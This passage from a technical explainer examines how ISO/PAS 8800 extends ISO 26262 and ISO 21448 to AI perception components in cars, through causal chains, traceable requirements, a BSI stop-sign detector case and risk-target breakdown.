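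*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes its statistical methods as largely applicable to any technology, though machine learning needs extra care because of problems such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely. On that view, the change is less about AI than about functions that must cope with open traffic.

### Confidence in tools and frameworks

Part 8 of ISO 26262 deals with the risk that a development tool introduces an error into the product or fails to detect one. Engineers assess whether a tool malfunction could do either and how likely they would be to notice it, then use the answers to assign a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification, and the most rigorous qualification is required at level 3.

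Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI development frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build and train networks. ISO states that it adapted part of this material from the general treatment of framework confidence in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The clause covers frameworks separately from other tools and adds principles for training and evaluating models.

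A faulty training framework is harder to notice than a faulty compiler. If it slightly miscalculates some updates to the weights, the network may still work, but less well than it should. Tests on separate data can reveal the poor performance, whatever its cause. They protect much less against the defective labelling tool if the team also used it to label the test data. The network would then miss partly hidden signs, and the test would count those misses as correct. Hawkins stresses that people outside the development team should create the verification data, but this helps little if they use the same faulty tool.

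Other parts of the supporting processes carry over more directly. Mickle and Nelson note that dataset requirements must meet Part 8's criteria for safety requirements. Developers must be able to trace each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirements and update it when the system or its input space changes.

### When a QM rating misleads

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that AI components rated QM can still affect safety. Their example is a hands-off driving function that steers the car on motorways while the driver remains responsible.

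In the scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the function becomes available. The driver activates it and lets go of the wheel. The car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Under ISO 26262, Abbaspour and colleagues rated this as S2 (severe injury, survival probable), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normal controllability), which results in QM. Their ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability classes but did not include exposure. Since both classes were above zero, they had to assess the residual risk. They assumed, without measuring it, that this risk was too high, and derived further requirements from that assumption.

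One class higher for either exposure or controllability would have raised the rating from QM to ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues observe that drivers may not know under which conditions hands-off driving is safe, which makes it doubtful that they could normally control the situation. A stricter hazard analysis might therefore have exposed part of the problem within ISO 26262. The broader argument still holds, because a low ASIL can result from a situation being rare, and functional insufficiencies need to be examined even in rare situations.

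The rating also affects whether a team applies ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO, the document applies if safety requirements are allocated to the AI technology. A team that looks only at ISO 26262 may find no such requirements for a QM component and therefore not apply ISO/PAS 8800. In the Qualcomm example, the requirement comes from the SOTIF analysis, which calls for diverse sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

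The derived numbers are illustrative. One requirement allows the software one false classification of the road in ten hours, or one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour. The paper's sample target is at most one undesired event per million kilometres, so drivers and the other safeguards would have to keep at least 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from leading to such an event. The paper offers no evidence that they would.

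### Experience in companies

There is still little evidence on how companies combine the documents. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers, then asked six others to evaluate the resulting guidance. Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the thesis found no formal application of it in practice.

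Participants reported conflicts between requirements from different standards and a heavy burden of verification. One considered the prescribed failure analysis unrealistic for software, which can have millions of failure modes, and said companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything it requires. Another warned that the automated tools for building and releasing software may introduce new errors, which is the concern clause 15 addresses. Several wanted safety work to run alongside development because software changes too often for a team to rebuild its safety case after every update.

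Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, has proposed a single lifecycle that combines ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, using an AI-based motor controller as its example. This could reduce duplicated work but would not by itself resolve conflicting requirements.

The interviews show more about ISO 26262 than about ISO/PAS 8800, because so few companies had adopted the newer standard that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld used the older one as a proxy. They acknowledge that some findings may not transfer. Most first-round participants also worked in Sweden, where the car industry has a mature safety culture, so companies elsewhere may find the combination even harder.

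## How SOTIF's causal chain is extended into the AI model

ISO 21448 uses a chain of events to describe how a hazard can arise without a fault. A triggering condition, such as fog, activates a functional insufficiency, such as a detector's poor performance at low contrast. The detector's output is then wrong and the vehicle behaves hazardously, for example by driving past a stop sign. Vehicle engineers can use this chain to decide that the car needs map data showing stop signs or must slow down in fog. The team that trains the detector also has to know why it performs poorly, so ISO/PAS 8800 extends the chain back into the model and its development.

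### From a wrong output to its root cause

Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 contains the extended chain. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) reports that a triggering condition can set off either a fault or a functional insufficiency and cause an AI error, which may then spread from one component to the rest of the AI system. Engineers can therefore use the same chain to describe a flipped bit and a gap in the training data, although ISO 26262 still governs faults in hardware and ordinary code. Clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their impact on safety, which is useful because a detector that misses a sign in one frame and finds it in the next may do no harm.

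Clause 6.7.2 covers classes of root causes. Jama Software (2025), a supplier of requirements management tools, divides the causes of a model's functional insufficiencies into data-related issues (clause 11) and design-related issues (clause 10). Gaps in the specification, which ISO 21448 already recognizes, are another cause. If a detector misses stop signs in fog, the cause might be any of the following.

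| Origin | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody stated how dense the fog may be | Define the fog range in the input space |
| Data | The training set has few foggy images | Collect or generate more |
| Training | Training ended before the network had learned the rarer, foggy examples | Change the training settings and retrain |
| Model | The network shrinks each image until a distant sign is only a few pixels wide | Choose a network that keeps more detail |

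A wrong diagnosis can waste time and money on the wrong fix. For example, training on another 10,000 foggy images will do little to help a network if the sign is only a few grey pixels in its input.

Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require the safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies in the chain, but this is difficult in practice. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA altered 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, including adding fog, adding rain and changing the brightness, and tried to explain how these changes affected the path planned by an AI driving model. SHAP, a popular tool, ranks input features by their contribution to a prediction. In one case, it ranked altered brightness eighth, although brightness was the real cause of a 32-metre deviation.

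Priyadershi and colleagues argue that a ranking cannot provide the directed chain that clause 6.7.1 describes, and recommend causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows. But their own causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to the deviation, while a simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. They also acknowledge that they read the specification's requirement for causal evidence strictly, and that a looser reading would weaken the case for causal models. For now, a team would probably learn more from changing one condition at a time and measuring the result.

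### Burton's model

Before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, had already traced the chain into the model by adapting the sequence of fault, error and failure that safety engineers used. In Burton's version, causes such as an incomplete specification or unsuitable training data create an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs expose that insufficiency and lead the model to produce a wrong output. A failure follows only if post-processing does not compensate for that output and the system acts unsafely.

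Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to a causal model of this kind. The published chain, in clause 6.7.1, has much the same order. It differs mainly in including faults as well as insufficiencies, whereas Burton leaves hardware and software faults to existing standards.

Developers can intervene at each link. Burton's example is a pedestrian detector, and the analysis includes these cases:

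| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Robustness certificates |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Conditions have shifted since training | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

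In the last case, safety depends on detecting the problem while the car is driving, because developers cannot train the model for a change that has not happened yet.

Burton also defines when a system is acceptably safe. Let A be the set of inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the driving environment, and G the set of inputs for which the output meets its safety guarantees. The system is acceptable if

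P(G | A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs in open traffic, so developers can only estimate this probability from samples.

Burton therefore supplements the measured failure rate with tests of particular properties of the model, evidence on safeguards during operation, and measures taken during design. One property to test is the distribution of errors. Post-processing can often filter out sporadic errors, even frequent ones, but consecutive errors are harder to detect. Missed objects are also harder to catch than false detections, because a false detection leaves an output to check.

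### Deriving and tracing the requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 turns the causal chain into a rule for writing requirements. As Hawkins restates it, every refined AI safety requirement must do one of two things:

- trace to a safety requirement allocated to the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario; or
- address and trace to a potential influencing factor or root cause of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

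A requirement to detect stop signs within a certain distance meets the first condition because the vehicle needs that distance to stop. A requirement to maintain performance in dense fog meets the second because fog is a known triggering condition. A requirement for 99% accuracy meets neither unless developers can identify the hazard or cause it addresses. Developers must also justify that the requirements are a reasonable way to achieve the allocated safety requirements or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

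Abbaspour and colleagues list other inputs that the specification recommends for this work, including the input space definition, safety analyses and insufficiencies discovered during operation. Developers can therefore still add requirements after the car goes on sale.

The team must also report back to the vehicle level if the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements or fulfils them in only part of the input space. Engineers responsible for the encompassing system can then add another sensor, restrict the function or change what they require of the detector.

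### BSI's stop sign case

Hawkins's use case for BSI follows one set of requirements through this process. The vehicle-level analysis starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers combine it with the number of signs the car will encounter to find the acceptable probability of missing a single sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so they also consider how many detections the car's decision component needs before it acts. The vehicle's top speed and its worst-case braking performance determine how early those detections must come. Three requirements result:

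- **SR1:** The detector must find stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- **SR3:** The detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The wording of SR2 in the use case is ambiguous, but this seems to be its intended meaning. At 20 frames per second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign every five seconds on average, so the decision component must not brake for a single detection. SR3 addresses misplaced signs, which may appear to apply to the wrong road. The car could then brake abruptly for a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway.

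The team training the network needs targets it can calculate from images. Hawkins combines the three requirements into a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Precision is the fraction of reported signs that are real, and recall is the fraction of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, and mAP averages this over the object classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box well enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels they cover, which gives a score of 0.6.

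A single score helps in choosing between models, but it loses information. Average precision is calculated over many confidence thresholds, while the car uses only one, so a score of 0.90 does not by itself imply detection in 95% of frames. Pixel overlap also does not measure distance in metres. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the chosen score satisfies all three safety requirements, including a calculation of real distances from the images.

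A second machine-learning requirement extends the 0.90 target across the expected ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Five data requirements follow from these targets:

- Images must be representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
- All signs must be ones found on UK roads.
- Each labelled box must contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it.
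- Each type of sign must have the same number of samples.
- The samples must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The team's images of German roads showed 43 classes of sign, and the team removed the classes that do not apply in the UK. This satisfies the second data requirement as written, but the data still lacks British signs that do not appear on German roads. To balance the classes, the team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer images of the common speed limit signs.

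The shortage of heavy-rain images shows how tracing works. The team found it by comparing the dataset with the requirement to cover all combinations. That requirement exists because the detector must reach its target in heavy rain, which supports the detection of stop signs in 95% of frames. The team filled the gap by adding rain and glare with generative AI and fog with simple mathematical models. People checked random samples of the generated images. But the verification images also include synthetic conditions. If the same method produces both sets, a detector may learn to cope with artificial rain and pass the test without being much better in real rain.

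The team then trained many candidate models, starting from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. From those that met both machine-learning requirements, it chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

To verify the model, the team added increasing artificial haze to images until the model no longer met its target. The selected model kept the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but meeting a fixed score does not show that. The team would also have to work out what real-road visibility corresponds to 0.5. If the input space includes thicker fog, the result is a known insufficiency that the team must report. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle engineers might then require operation only up to a certain level of fog.

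### Why an average can hide missed signs

SR1 permits misses in 5% of frames, and its safety depends heavily on how those misses are distributed. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the camera records 20 frames of each stop sign and the car counts a sign as seen if the detector finds it in at least 10. The detector finds the sign in 98.5% of frames in clear air but only 30% in fog, and 5% of signs appear in fog. Its average is

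0.95 × 98.5% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 95.1%,

so it meets the requirement. In clear air the car misses practically no signs. In fog, even if the frames are independent of one another, the detector falls short of 10 detections for about 95% of signs. The car therefore misses about 4.8% of all stop signs.

If the detector instead found signs in 95% of frames everywhere, with independent errors, the car would miss only about 5 signs in 10 billion. The frame averages are almost identical, yet the first car misses nearly 90 million times as many signs. Hawkins's robustness requirement would probably expose the problem if the team calculates the score separately for fog, but a single score for a mixed test set could hide it again.

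In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set requirements that limit consecutive errors for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its motorway lane. They start with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour on the probability that the car leaves its safe area. From this they derive that the error in the car's estimated position may exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames only with a very small probability. The model that detects lane markings must reach a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

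The derivation still seems to assume that frames are independent. One intermediate limit allows the detector to report no marking in up to 79.8% of frames. This matches the result for independent frames, where the probability of 94 empty frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues warn that a systematic failure, such as one caused by a gap in the data, can persist with certainty, and that developers must eliminate such failures because a probabilistic guarantee does not cover them. Developers therefore still need to find the root cause of errors even when the error rate is low enough.

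### Joining the evidence in an assurance argument

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument, which combines evidence about the model with evidence from ISO 26262. For the stop sign detector, the main claim would be that the AI system creates no unreasonable risk. One branch would cover random hardware faults and classic systematic faults under ISO 26262, with evidence including chip failure rates and code tests. A second branch would cover functional insufficiencies, with evidence from the requirements, data, training and haze test. Hawkins develops only the second branch and assumes that engineers deal with the faults elsewhere.

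Good results in one branch can't make up for poor results in the other. Tests of the model are meaningful only if the chip and the code run it correctly, and a reliable chip is of little use if the model's answer is wrong. If the car in the illustration passes ten stop signs an hour, it misses one about every two hours, even if its hardware has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Annex B of the specification gives an example of such an argument, though companies do not have to follow it. The version in ISO's August 2024 draft includes "assurance claim points", places where developers give reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the stop sign case, a claim point would be useful where the team infers performance in real fog from artificial haze. Burton describes the step from test results to actual performance as a "leap of faith" that developers should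 make as small as possible.

### Who breaks down the risk target?

The argument has to start from measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used the two older standards to break down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into these targets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, objects that those standards do not provide what is needed to do this for Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions without the driver watching the road. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about the method.

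The problem is smaller when a driver supervises the car. In the framework's example, a lane-keeping system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it, and engineers can demonstrate that rate by driving. At Level 3 the driver is no longer an immediate fallback, so the target is much stricter and meeting it depends more on the perception system.

BMW's approach is to measure the components and use the results to calculate the risk of the complete system. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, giving estimated miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without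 a miss. But this hundredfold reduction in testing is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and fog can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time.

The specification does not give engineers a method for dividing up the risk of an entire vehicle. That omission is fair for a document about AI elements, since its stated scope leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle level, but engineers still need the method. Even the BSI case starts from a "permissible number" of missed signs without stating the number or how to choose it. Shahbeigi and colleagues demonstrate a numerical breakdown, but only for a car that drives at constant speed and does not overtake.

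A newer project is meant to provide such numbers. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 王 (2026) reported in September that China's standards administration had approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, with participants from countries including Germany, France and Japan. This is China's first leading role in an international standard in this field.

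Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the project's main aim was to set quantitative indicators and risk controls from safety analysis to monitoring in operation. Li gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would have to divide among AI subsystems in different scenarios. Under the statistical model used for SOTIF validation targets, about 30,000 hours without an incident would demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, which is a feasible amount of testing for a test fleet. The announcement does not define "incident", so it is unclear how strict the limit is. If the term means any dangerous failure, the limit is 10,000 times looser than the 10⁻⁸ per hour in the lane-centring example. The announcement also does not explain how the project relates to the planned ISO 8800 series.
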